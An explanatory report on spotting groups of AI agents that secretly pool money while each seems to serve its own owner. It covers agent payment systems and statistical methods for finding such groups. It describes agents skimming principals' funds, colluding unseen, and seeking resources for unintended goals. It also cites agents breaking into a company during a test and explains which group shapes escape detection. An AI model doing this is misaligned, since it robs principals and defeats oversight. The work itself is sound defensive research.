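# Detecting coordinated accumulation by many AI agents that each appear to act for their own owner

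## Delegated agents and how a group of them could accumulate resources

A delegated agent is an AI agent that a person or organisation, called its principal, has authorised to act, spend or earn on their behalf. It is usually a large language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. If those tools include a payment card or a trading account, the agent can book a flight, pay for a database query or sell a service to another agent, many times an hour and with nobody watching each step.

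With many such agents operating, some of them could accumulate money as a group while each account looked like an ordinary customer's. How hard such a group is to detect depends a good deal on how agents get money, because the payment method determines which records exist and who can read them.

### How an agent comes to hold money

The most familiar route is the principal's own card. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise an agent to make purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase. Principals seem wary about how much they hand over to agents. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, 36% of those who use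 a personal agent had set up a separate credit card for it, and 9% gave it unlimited access to their financial details, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Salesforce* (2026).

A cryptocurrency wallet involves fewer institutions. An address on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, as Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. One person can create many addresses, and toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit let an agent create and manage wallets itself.

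Wallets also suit very small payments, which card networks handle badly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flat $0.30 card fee, which would take nearly all of a $0.31 payment. The most widely used protocol for payments of this size is x402, named after a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes how a payment works. An agent requests a resource, such as one call to a data service, and the server replies with the code and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer the money, almost always in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the authorisation, puts the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee. No human approves any step between signature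 and settlement.

Among other standards, Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that the user authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an assistant. Under MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, an agent can authorise a spending limit once and then stream small payments against it. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* notes that these streams don't need a blockchain transaction for each call, so outsiders have less to examine on the public ledger.

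Even a fully public ledger does not record who is responsible for a payment. Jin and colleagues distinguish an agent's registered identity, the owner who holds that identity, and the wallet used for the agent's transactions, whose address may differ from the owner's. There may also be an operator who controls many of these wallets.

### How large agent commerce is

Payment counts are large, but the average payment is small. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, a proposal for safer payments between agents, cite over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026 and more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October. Hodge, writing in September, counted 198.9 million payments across three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total, or roughly 26 cents each. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on the Base blockchain alone in thirty days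 up to early August, worth $639,049 and made by 16,892 buyers.

Much of this activity is not agents buying things. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 and traced the paying wallets to their funders. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a provably closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets in the same linked cluster, which might be manufactured traffic or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% reached a party outside any cluster they could resolve. Counting wallets separately also understates how concentrated the payments are. The busiest 112 of the 491,587 paying wallets made more than half of all payments, but after grouping wallets by operator, just three operators account for more than half.

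A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, so Hodge tried to estimate how much of the traffic comes from agents. After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, he had $25.62 million left. A permissive test attributed 7.5% of that to agents and a strict one 0.6%. He estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, about what the strict test implies. He concedes that the tests may undercount agents, because they treat an agent as a script if it repeatedly pays one service the same price.

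The number of registered identities is no better as a measure of how many agents are active, and it is even worse as a measure of how many are independent. BNB Smart Chain held 62% of the 386,665 identities that Jin and colleagues counted in August, but only 2% of the feedback records created when others rate an agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

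Purchases by card are harder still to count. Salesforce forecast that AI would play a part in $75.8 billion of online sales around Black Friday 2026, yet only 8% of consumers had let an AI make a purchase for them, according to TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026). An AI can play a part in a sale by recommending a product, without having any power to spend. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) explains that Adobe's Cyber Monday figures count visitors who reach a shop through a link from an AI service, so they also don't show how often an AI handled the whole purchase. None of these figures shows how many agents spend by card or how much money they control.

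Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* separates consumer-sized purchases, which work well on cards, from the tiny payments that one program makes to another. Researchers can study the tiny payments because many of them settle in public. The larger sums would matter more to anyone accumulating money, but they are recorded privately by banks, card networks and shops.

### What coordinated accumulation means

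Coordinated accumulation occurs when a group of agents builds up money, computing power or influence toward a common end that their principals did not set. The agents can pool resources by moving them from many accounts to a common holder, which leaves a trail of transfers. They can also act in concert without passing money between them, by keeping their resources where they are and using them toward the same end. For instance, they might all buy the same scarce asset or decline to bid against one member of the group.

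Suppose 2,000 out of 1,000,000 delegated agents each hold back $250 a month from what they earn or manage. Together they accumulate $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year. If they pool the money, 2,000 streams lead to one holder, perhaps through several intermediate accounts. If they instead keep it in separate accounts and coordinate how they use it, an investigator has only 2,000 balances that differ slightly from what the owners would have expected.

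The example is hypothetical and large by the standards of today's public ledgers. Its monthly total is more than three-quarters of what Jin and colleagues saw settle through x402 on Base in thirty days, when the average buyer spent about $38. A missing $250 would stand out there, but it could easily pass for normal variation on a card that pays for a household's groceries and travel, or in a small firm's purchasing account.

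Writers on AI risk worry about accumulation because money is useful for almost any purpose. In Marino and Juels's account, imperfect training may leave an AI system with goals its developers never intended, and money and other resources make those goals easier to reach, whatever they are. Seeking resources is then an instrumental goal, meaning one adopted because it serves another. Evaluators therefore treat the ability to acquire resources as a dangerous capability in its own right. For example, the evaluation group METR has tested whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet as part of judging whether it could copy itself and survive unaided. Ordinary commerce is a troubling route to resources because it requires no break-in, and the agent does what its principal authorised until it diverts part of the proceeds.

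Early gains might also compound. In negotiation experiments, more capable agents secured better terms. According to Reid and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from this to a loop in which capable agents make more money in open markets, the money buys more computing power, and the computing power makes them more capable. The last link in particular is an extrapolation, because renting more computing power lets an agent run for longer or in more copies but does not obviously make it better at business. Reid and colleagues observe that wealth and capability already reinforce each other in human society, and they expect agents to speed this up.

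Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of agents accumulating resources on a large scale for their own ends. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the related idea of agents capturing the infrastructure they work in was well grounded in theory but had not yet been observed at scale. The best-known rich agent is probably Terminal of Truths, a single agent that acted in public. It received a wallet holding a token named $GOAT and promoted the token, and its holdings passed $1 million. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if anyone routinely ran checks that could find a hidden group.

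### Four cases that look alike from outside

Imagine an investigator who has somehow learned that the same 2,000 accounts each run $250 short every month. At least four explanations would fit.

The accounts may all be Sybil identities, which appear independent but have a single controller. The controller could be a person or a company. Reid and colleagues also consider a single agent that registers itself many times, or one that compromises other people's agents and acts through them.

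The accounts may instead belong to 2,000 separate people who have agreed to act together and have instructed their agents to do so. A savings club or a cartel would produce this pattern. In this case the agents are following their owners' instructions, and whether anything is wrong depends on what the owners agreed to.

Agents of unrelated owners might also coordinate without their owners' knowledge. The evidence for this comes mostly from laboratories. Reid and colleagues cite work by Riedl in which agents, when prompted to reason about what other agents might do, organised themselves into groups with stable roles that no principal had assigned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages during a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but those agents all belonged to OpenAI. Neither example involves unrelated owners' money, so accumulation through this kind of coordination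 remains a conjecture.

Finally, there may be no coordination. If 2,000 principals use the same model, and that model tends to leave a $250 reserve in an account to cover fees, the total is still $500,000 a month. This is common-cause correlation, meaning similar behaviour that comes from a shared model, instructions or news. Reid and colleagues warn that in open environments nobody deploying an agent can observe how many others rely on the same model, which makes the innocent explanation hard to confirm or exclude.

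Strictly defined, coordinated accumulation includes cases where agents coordinate without their owners' knowledge or a controller hijacks other people's agents, but not cases where the owners set the common goal themselves. An outside observer sees accounts and payments and has to infer who set the goal, so any practical method will detect groups of all these kinds, and someone will have to sort them. The table gives a rough guide to what each kind of evidence could contribute.

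| Evidence | One controller | Owners who have agreed | Agents coordinating unknown to owners | Same model, no coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control (common funding, devices or credentials) | Strongest here | Little, since the owners are separate | Little, since the owners are separate | Little, and rightly so |
| Money flows | Only if the group pools | Only if the group pools | Only if the group pools | No common holder to find |
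| Matching behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a false alarm |
| Market outcomes | If the group is large enough to affect a market | Same condition | Same condition | Can imitate collusion |
| Messages and internal activity | May reveal the controller's instructions | May reveal the owners' instructions | Most direct evidence, if anyone can read it | May show that no exchange took place |

Looking for matching behaviour can detect the widest range of cases, but it is the least able to distinguish agents that are coordinating from those that are not. Checking for shared control is much more specific, but it could find nothing among 2,000 agents whose owners have never met. If those agents coordinate without paying one another, tracing transfers would also find nothing, and detection would depend mostly on what the agents communicate or compute.

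### Why checking accounts one at a time fails

Account-level monitoring evaluates each account using only its own record. A bank might flag a payment above some value, a burst of activity, or a purchase out of keeping with the customer's history. This works against a thief who empties one account, but it does badly against all three kinds of coordinated group. A single controller can split a large sum into payments that each fall below the threshold. Owners who have agreed to coordinate will not complain, and their instructions are genuine. Where agents coordinate secretly, the credentials are valid, the merchants may be ordinary, and $250 is small compared with the account's usual turnover.

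Agents make thresholds harder to set. Hodge points out that x402 payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold, because monitoring teams calibrated both for human customers. The payments also have no confirmation step where a person might pause over an odd one. Even better thresholds would leave the underlying difficulty, because coordination is a relation between accounts and does not appear in the record of any one account.

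Group-level detection therefore tests whether a set of accounts shows a pattern that no member shows alone. It can succeed without identifying the members. An analyst might establish that about $500,000 a month is going missing among the million agents without being able to identify any agent responsible.

Precision and recall measure how well a method identifies the group's members. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group's members that the method flags. If it flags 5,000 accounts and 1,500 of them belong to the group of 2,000, precision is 30% and recall is 75%. The method has missed 500 members and cast suspicion on 3,500 innocent owners. Neither measure is enough alone, because flagging all million accounts would achieve perfect recall with a precision of 0.2%.

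Supervised detection trains on confirmed past cases, but none exist for accumulation by agents. Ling and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because there is no list of genuine and manufactured x402 payers. They had people label a sample, trained models on those labels, and applied the models to the 457,400 payers whose payments their clusters could not explain. The models flagged 88% as behaving like manufactured traffic. The researchers do not treat this result as validation. Honest agents are also automated and repetitive, so the labels may only reflect the annotators' stereotype of fake traffic.

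Unsupervised detection needs no past cases and only looks for unusual patterns. On the same data, Ling and colleagues ran a procedure in which each wallet repeatedly takes on the group label most common among the wallets it trades with, weighted by the number of payments. The procedure grouped the wallets into stars, each with many payers around one recipient, and the twenty largest stars accounted for 93% of all payments. As they acknowledge, a legitimate shop with many customers also forms a star, so the procedure could show that groups existed but not which were legitimate.

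## Detecting a group when no member stands out: the statistics

In the earlier example, 2,000 agents in a population of a million each hold back $250 a month. Suppose an analyst scores every account each month by taking the amount by which its balance fell short of a forecast and dividing it by the standard deviation of such shortfalls (a measure of how much they usually vary). Honest accounts' scores average 0, and if the standard deviation is $500, holding back $250 raises a member's score by 0.5. The analyst can learn almost nothing about any single account from one month's score, since 31% of honest accounts score above 0.5 by chance.

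### Flagging the highest scores

Longer records help. The analyst can add up an account's scores for 16 months and divide by 4, the square root of 16. If the months are independent, the combined scores of honest accounts still have a standard deviation of 1, while a member's combined score averages 2. About 1,000 of the 2,000 members then score above 2, but so do about 22,700 honest accounts, or 2.3% of them. Flagging every account above 2 would give a recall of 50% but a precision of only 4%.

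The precision is low because of the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to the group before anyone looks at the scores. For every member there are 499 honest accounts. A score above 2 is about 22 times as likely for a member as for an honest account, which shortens the odds against membership from 499 to 1 to about 23 to 1. A higher threshold improves precision but loses most of the group:

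| Threshold for the combined score | Honest accounts above it | Members above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,300 | 1,683 | 1% | 84% |
| 2 | 22,700 | 1,000 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 317 | 19% | 16% |
| 4 | 32 | 45 | 59% | 2% |

Waiting would eventually solve this. After 64 months, a member's combined score averages 4, and a threshold of 4 flags half the group along with only 32 honest accounts. But by then the group would have accumulated $32 million.

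A second kind of evidence works faster. Suppose a score based on something other than balances separates members from honest accounts equally well. Requiring both scores to exceed 2 leaves about 500 members and 520 honest accounts, so precision rises from 4% to 49% while recall falls to 25%. This calculation assumes the two scores' errors are independent, but an honest customer with unusual habits might well score high on both.

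### The total, and the baseline it depends on

An analyst can use the same data to detect that a group exists long before being able to identify its members. In an honest population, the sum of a million combined scores averages 0, and its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) is 1,000, the square root of a million. The 2,000 members add an average of 2 each, or 4,000 in total, which puts the sum 4 standard errors above its expected value. Chance alone would produce a sum that high about once in 30,000 attempts. The analyst would have strong evidence that something had shifted, but 96% of the accounts flagged at a threshold of 2 would be innocent.

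Summing can reveal the group because the members' shifts add up in proportion to their number, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the population. To be detected, a group therefore needs to be large compared with that square root. If it had 100 members instead of 2,000, it would add only 200 to the sum, a fifth of a standard error.

This test depends on an accurate expected value. Averaged over the whole population, the group's effect on the score is only 0.001 standard deviations a month, or 50 cents per account, so the analyst must know what honest accounts would have done to within a small fraction of that. If a bank introduced a 50-cent monthly fee and the forecasts missed it, the sum would be 4 standard errors above its expected value even with no group present. More data makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the forecast error stays the same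 size. After 64 months, a forecast error of 25 cents would be enough to produce the same false signal.

Work on AI agents has made the same assumption. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes several tests for collusion, one of which assumes that honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), with a known mean and variance. In a controlled experiment, the researcher can measure that mean and variance by running agents that do not collude, but in a real economy nobody can observe how the same period would have gone without the group.

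An analyst can estimate the baseline from the accounts themselves by using an estimator that treats the group's members as outliers. Subtracting the population's average score would make this test useless, because the scores would then sum to zero by construction. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) shows that an analyst can recover the honest average without assuming anything about how the outliers behave, with an error that shrinks to zero as the population grows. The number of outliers only has to be below half the population by a margin much larger than the square root of the population size. A group of 2,000 in a million easily meets that condition.

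However, their method relies on the exact shape of the normal distribution, and customers' balances are unlikely to follow it so closely. An error that vanishes in the limit may still exceed 0.001 standard deviations in a real population. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the baseline can lead to large differences in later results.

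### Higher criticism

A less fragile approach is to count how many accounts have high scores and compare that with the number expected by chance. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a story about a researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the count is larger than chance would explain, and called this higher criticism.

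Tukey used a single threshold. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea to all of them. Let α be the share of honest accounts that would exceed some threshold, F the share of all accounts that actually exceed it, and N the number of accounts. The excess, measured in standard errors, is

HC(α) = √N × (F − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The higher criticism statistic is the largest value of HC(α) over all α up to some limit, often one half. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many members there are or how far their scores have shifted.

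In the running example, an honest population would have about 1,350 combined scores above 3, with a standard error of 37. With the group present there are about 1,664, an excess of 8.6 standard errors. The excess is 6.4 standard errors at a threshold of 2 and 8.1 at a threshold of 4. All three exceed the 4 standard errors from the sum.

The statistic is the largest of many values, so it tends to be positive even in an honest population and needs a stricter cutoff than a single test. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations with 125,000 honest scores, in which a version of the statistic that leaves out the most extreme results exceeded 4.98 only once in a thousand runs. That cutoff barely changed as the number of scores grew, so a value of 8.6 would also be convincing in a population of a million.

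The best threshold is well above 2, where the members' scores are centred. Few members score above 3, but raising the threshold removes honest accounts even faster than members, so members make up a larger share of the accounts that remain.

Counting high scores also still works when the average is slightly wrong. The 50-cent error that pushed the sum up by 4 standard errors would add only about 18 accounts above 3, which is half a standard error of the count. Even if the analyst subtracts the population's own average and divides by its own standard deviation, which forces the sum to zero, the count above 3 is still about 6.5 standard errors higher than expected without a group.

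But the count depends heavily on the spread of honest scores. If their standard deviation is 1.02 instead of 1, about 285 extra honest accounts exceed 3, nearly as many as the 315 that the group adds. An average correlation of less than 0.003 between an account's scores in different months would be enough to cause this error, and customers' habits surely produce a stronger correlation than that.

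An example from genetics shows how much the baseline matters. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin looked for genes that differ between two types of leukaemia, using measurements of 3,571 genes in 38 patients. Higher criticism gave a score of 6.1. When they assumed that the rescaled measurements of unaffected genes were normal, the probability of such a score by chance was about 1 in 20,000. When they instead built a baseline by shuffling the data 1,000 times, the probability was about 1 in 100. Both results point to a real difference, but the second is much weaker evidence.

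An analyst with account records could similarly shuffle each account's months, which breaks any link in timing between accounts. That wouldn't help with this test, because a member that is short every month is still short after shuffling. The baseline for raised scores has to come from elsewhere, such as a period before the suspected group existed or a population that could not have taken part.

### The gap between detecting and identifying

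Donoho and Jin use two quantities, β and r, to describe how small a group's shift can become before no test can detect it. The group's share of a population of size N is N^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer group. The value of r sets the size of the shift, which is √(2r ln N) standard deviations. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, detection becomes possible when r exceeds β − 1/2. For rarer groups, with β between 3/4 and 1, r has to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))².

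As N grows, any test for a group below this detection boundary becomes no better than guessing, even if the analyst knows the group's size and shift in advance. Above the boundary, the best possible test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both fall towards zero. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism also achieves this everywhere above the boundary as N grows, even if the analyst knows neither the group's size nor its shift.

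For 100 members in a million, the share is 1 in 10,000, so β is 2/3 and r must exceed 1/6 for the group to be detectable. This corresponds to a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. According to the 2014 review, picking out the individual members is possible when r exceeds β, which here means a shift of about 4.3 standard deviations. With a monthly shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the shift in the combined score would be large enough to detect the group after about 18 months and to pick out its members after about 74.

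In between, an analyst can in theory establish that a group exists without being able to list its members reliably. The usual methods for listing members control the false discovery rate (the expected share of wrong names on the list), and they return very few names when the shifts are weak. In the example with 2,000 members and a combined shift of 2, keeping precision at 95% would require a threshold of about 5.4, which on average fewer than one of the members would pass. The analyst might still learn roughly how large the group is, because an extension of higher criticism estimates the fraction of shifted scores.

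These limits are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the population grows without bound. A million accounts are too few for the figure of 2.1 to be useful in practice. At that shift, the 100 members would add about 9 accounts above a threshold of 3.5. An honest population already has about 233 accounts there, give or take 15, so no analyst would notice the addition.

With a shift of 3.5, detection becomes realistic. About 24 members would exceed a threshold of 4.2, compared with 13 honest accounts, an excess of 6.6 standard errors. But nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts would then be members, so detecting the group is no longer much easier than identifying its members. For a group this small in a population of a million, there is still a gap between detection and identification, but it is narrower than the figures of 2.1 and 4.3 suggest.

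Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample sizes "can become enormous" close to the boundary. For one combination of rarity and strength just inside it, they calculated an expected excess of 1.6 standard errors with a million scores, when chance alone would produce a maximum of roughly 2.3. With ten billion scores, the expected excess rose to 2.3, but the maximum from chance also rose, to 2.5. Further from the boundary, the method works at realistic sample sizes. In a simulation with 1,000 shifted scores in a million, a shift of about 2 was enough to produce results that the later review described as well separated from those without a group.

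### When only the correlation differs

In all of these examples the members' scores are a little too high. A more careful group could avoid this by holding back money in some months and returning it in others, or by moving in and out of an asset together, so that each account's own record looks exactly like an honest one. Account-level monitoring would then miss the group, however long the record. The members would differ from honest accounts only in that their scores rise and fall together.

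Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi studied an idealized version of this case in *Detection of correlations* (2011). The analyst sees one score for each of n accounts. If there is no group, the scores are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. If there is a group of k members, each score still has this distribution, but the scores of any two members have correlation ρ. We can think of a member's score as the sum of a part shared by the whole group, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the score's variance, and a part of its own.

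The simplest test, the total test, raises an alarm when the square of the total across all accounts is unusually large. In an honest population of n accounts, the total has variance n, because independent variations partly cancel. If k members have correlation ρ, their variations cancel less, which raises the variance to n + ρk(k − 1). Among a million accounts, 2,000 members with a correlation of 0.1 add about 400,000 to the variance, or 40% of what honest accounts would produce.

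Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that this test becomes reliable if ρk²/n grows without limit. If k²/n grows without limit but ρk²/n shrinks to zero, no test can work. So when a group is large compared with the square root of the population, an analyst with one score per account can do little better than add up the scores.

The 40% increase in variance falls well short of what the theorem requires. Here ρk²/n is 0.4, and the standard deviation of the total rises only from 1,000 to about 1,180. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would detect the group about 10% of the time. A better test wouldn't make detection reliable. Another of the paper's results, which applies directly to finite populations, implies that the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 0.3 for every possible test with these values.

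Repeated observations would help the analyst estimate the variance of the total, but 16 monthly totals would leave a standard error of about 35% on that estimate, almost as large as the effect. Reaching 4 standard errors would take about 200 independent totals, or more than 16 years of monthly data. Daily totals would be quicker, if the members' correlation also shows up from day to day and each day is independent of the last.

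Even then, the baseline problem recurs and is more severe. A correlation of just 0.0000004 among all million accounts would also raise the variance of the total by 40%. Real customers share paydays, holidays and often the same AI model, so their correlation is likely to be far higher. If it were 0.001, the variance of the total would be about a thousand times what it would be if the accounts were independent, and the group would increase it by only another 0.04%. High variance in the total would then show only that accounts move together, which is already expected of ordinary customers.

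### Searching for the correlated accounts

To avoid this, the analyst could look for a subset of accounts that move together more than the rest. The standard method, the generalized likelihood ratio test, tries every possible group and keeps the one that best fits the hypothesis of collusion. It performs badly with a single observation per account. Arias-Castro and colleagues showed that, in this setting, its errors do not vanish when the correlation is below 0.6 and the group grows more slowly than n^0.7, even in cases where the simple total succeeds. They knew of no other situation in which the test "fails so miserably".

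Searching every possible group for unusual scores fails because there are too many groups. The number of ways to choose 2,000 accounts from a million has more than 6,000 digits, and some of those choices will look like a coordinated group by accident. The 2,000 highest scores in an honest population, for example, all lie above 2.9, so they are close together and far from average. A real group whose scores had a correlation of 0.1 would stand out much less, because its average would typically be only about 0.3 away from zero and its scores would vary almost as widely as everyone else's.

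Small groups are even harder to detect from one observation. If k²/n is close to zero, as it is for 200 members in a million, the total is useless even when the members are perfectly correlated. The group can then be detected only if its members behave almost identically. An analyst could divide the range of scores into 1,000 bins that each hold about 1,000 honest accounts, give or take 32. Two hundred nearly equal scores would make one bin conspicuously full, but they would have to differ by much less than a thousandth of a standard deviation, which means a correlation above 0.999999. Copies of one program that all hold back the same proportion might come that close if they ran on identical accounts, but agents managing different people's money would not.

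Accidental resemblance fades with more observations, because two honest accounts that happen to match in one month usually diverge in the next. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) found that detection becomes easier once the number of observations per account reaches a large enough multiple of the logarithm of the number of accounts. For a million accounts, that logarithm is about 14. With far fewer observations, detection requires either a nearly perfect correlation or a group that is large compared with √n. With enough observations, an analyst can in some settings detect even a single weakly correlated pair. The search over subsets, which failed badly before, is then close to optimal over a wide range and detects smaller groups better than the total does.

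A simpler alternative is to compute the correlation of every pair of accounts and apply higher criticism to the results. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin tried this on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 500 observations of each. They reported satisfactory detection for several kinds of group, including one of 45 members with a correlation of 0.1. Detection is harder in a larger population. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, of which only 2 million lie inside a group of 2,000. At a correlation of 0.1, the analyst would need roughly 5,000 independent observations of each account for one of those pairs to stand out from the highest correlation that chance would produce. Pooling evidence across pairs reduces that number, but the analyst must again decide which pairs to pool.

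### Dense groups in a network

The analyst might have a network instead of correlations, with a link between any two accounts that paid each other, shared a device or behaved alike. A group would appear as a set of accounts with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Statisticians call this a planted dense subgraph. In the standard version, each pair of ordinary accounts is linked with probability p₀, and each pair inside the group with a higher probability p₁.

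Suppose the million accounts have 10 links each on average, and that each of 2,000 members has 5 additional links to other members. A member with 15 links is unremarkable, since about 8% of honest accounts have at least that many. The total number of links is also weak evidence, because the group adds only about 5,000 to 5 million, which is 2.2 standard errors. But an analyst who already knew which 2,000 accounts to check would easily detect the group, because those accounts have about 5,000 links among them where chance would produce 20.

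*Community Detection in Random Networks* (Arias-Castro and Verzelen, 2013) derived the minimum density at which any test can detect a group, and gave a test that reaches this limit, both when the background rate of links is known and when it is not. *Community Detection in Sparse Random Networks* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2013) extended the analysis to networks with few links, which are closer to how customers' payments look. An investigator would rarely know a group's exact size, but this may not matter much, because *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (2014) found the same limit, up to constant factors, when the size is random.

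A test that reaches the limit may be impossible to run. Finding the densest set of 2,000 accounts by trying every set means checking the same 6,000-digit number of possibilities, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. Searching for raised scores is much easier. As *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) explains for AI agents whose messages have each received a suspicion score, the best group of a given size is the set with the highest scores, so a computer only has to sort them. Sorting doesn't work for links and correlations because they belong to pairs, so choosing one account changes how suspicious the others look.

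The best-known example of the gap is the planted clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another in a network where other pairs are linked with probability one half. In a network of a million accounts, a clique of 40 would be larger than any that chance is likely to produce, so it is detectable in principle. Known fast algorithms need a clique on the order of the square root of the population, or around 1,000 accounts. Most researchers suspect that no fast algorithm can do much better, but nobody has proved it. Arias-Castro and colleagues likewise believe that their search for correlated accounts is fundamentally hard, but say they have no rigorous argument. They found a fast and nearly optimal test for some groups smaller than √n when the correlation is fixed and the number of observations is small.

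Dense subgraphs with more members than the square root of the population also seem to have a computational gap between detection and identification. Counting all the links is fast and may be enough to show that a group exists, but finding its members quickly appears to require a denser group. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies this gap, which remains a conjecture. The evidence comes from limits on a broad family of algorithms that compute relatively simple polynomials of the data, so a method outside that family could still close the gap.

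Because of these limits, practical methods look for groups that are easier to search for. Researchers who study paid-for reviews, for example, often search for sets of accounts that reviewed the same products. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020), a survey of that work, reports that this search takes a lot of computation when accounts need only a few products in common to count as a group, and that it tends to find small, tight groups. It could miss a large, loosely connected group of agents for both reasons.

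Whether a group can be detected depends on its shape as well as its density. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) gives limits for groups of any shape, in networks where links between ordinary accounts are common. A group with few links per member can be detected only if its total number of links, or the square of the number of links its best-connected member has, exceeds roughly the number of accounts in the network. In a network of a million accounts, a group in which one holder collects from 10,000 accounts meets this condition, because the square of 10,000 is 100 million. A chain of 2,000 accounts, each passing money to the next, has about 2,000 links and no member with more than two, so the pattern of links alone would not reveal it.

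## Signs that many accounts share one controller

If the 2,000 accounts in the running example share one controller, the way they were set up and operated may be better evidence of this than their balances. Someone had to open the accounts, put money in them and run the software that operates them. Doing this separately for each account takes a lot of effort, and a controller who avoids that effort leaves accounts that share a funding source, a device or a network address.

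### The Sybil problem

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the problem after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system might keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its operator cheats. If those machines are all one machine under several names, the extra copies give no protection.

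Without an authority to rely on, a participant has only one direct way to check that two identities belong to different computers. It can ask for something that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same few seconds. A participant might also accept identities that existing members vouch for. Douceur proved four results that limit how well this can work:

- A computer with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
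- If the tests happen at different times, one computer can take them one after another and present as many identities as it likes.
- If a new identity needs a certain number of vouchers, that many attackers working together can vouch for any number of false identities.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest computer can present several identities. With a million honest participants and ten vouchers required, it could present 100,000.

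The tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of accounts that must vouch for another exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Equal resources seem especially unlikely among AI agents, since anyone can rent more computing power by the hour.

The alternative is a trusted authority that certifies identities. Some systems rely on one implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified machines partly by their network addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to newer internet addresses would have removed much of that protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification could in principle eliminate Sybil attacks, but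 only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. Banks and card issuers check their customers' identities, and credentials that bind agents to owners would extend those checks. Where such credentials are missing, or one person can obtain several, an investigator has to look for common control among existing accounts.

The difference between identities and their controllers also matters in markets. Some market mechanisms are hard to manipulate when there are many participants, because no single participant can move prices. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies one such mechanism, which allocates bundles of goods at prices that roughly balance supply and demand. The mechanism stays hard for controllers with several identities to manipulate only if every controller's share of the identities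 shrinks towards zero as the market grows. A controller that keeps a fixed share can profit by coordinating what its identities report, even though no identity could gain much by misreporting alone. Our 2,000 accounts are 0.2% of a million, so they would probably have little effect on prices across the whole economy, but they would matter much more in a specialised market with 10,000 participants.

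### Linking accounts by what they share

Linking accounts starts with recording where each account's first money came from, which device and network address it uses, which card or bank account pays its bills, and when it was opened. Cryptocurrency projects have used such records to filter claims for airdrops, which are token giveaways to early users, because one person with many addresses can otherwise claim many shares.

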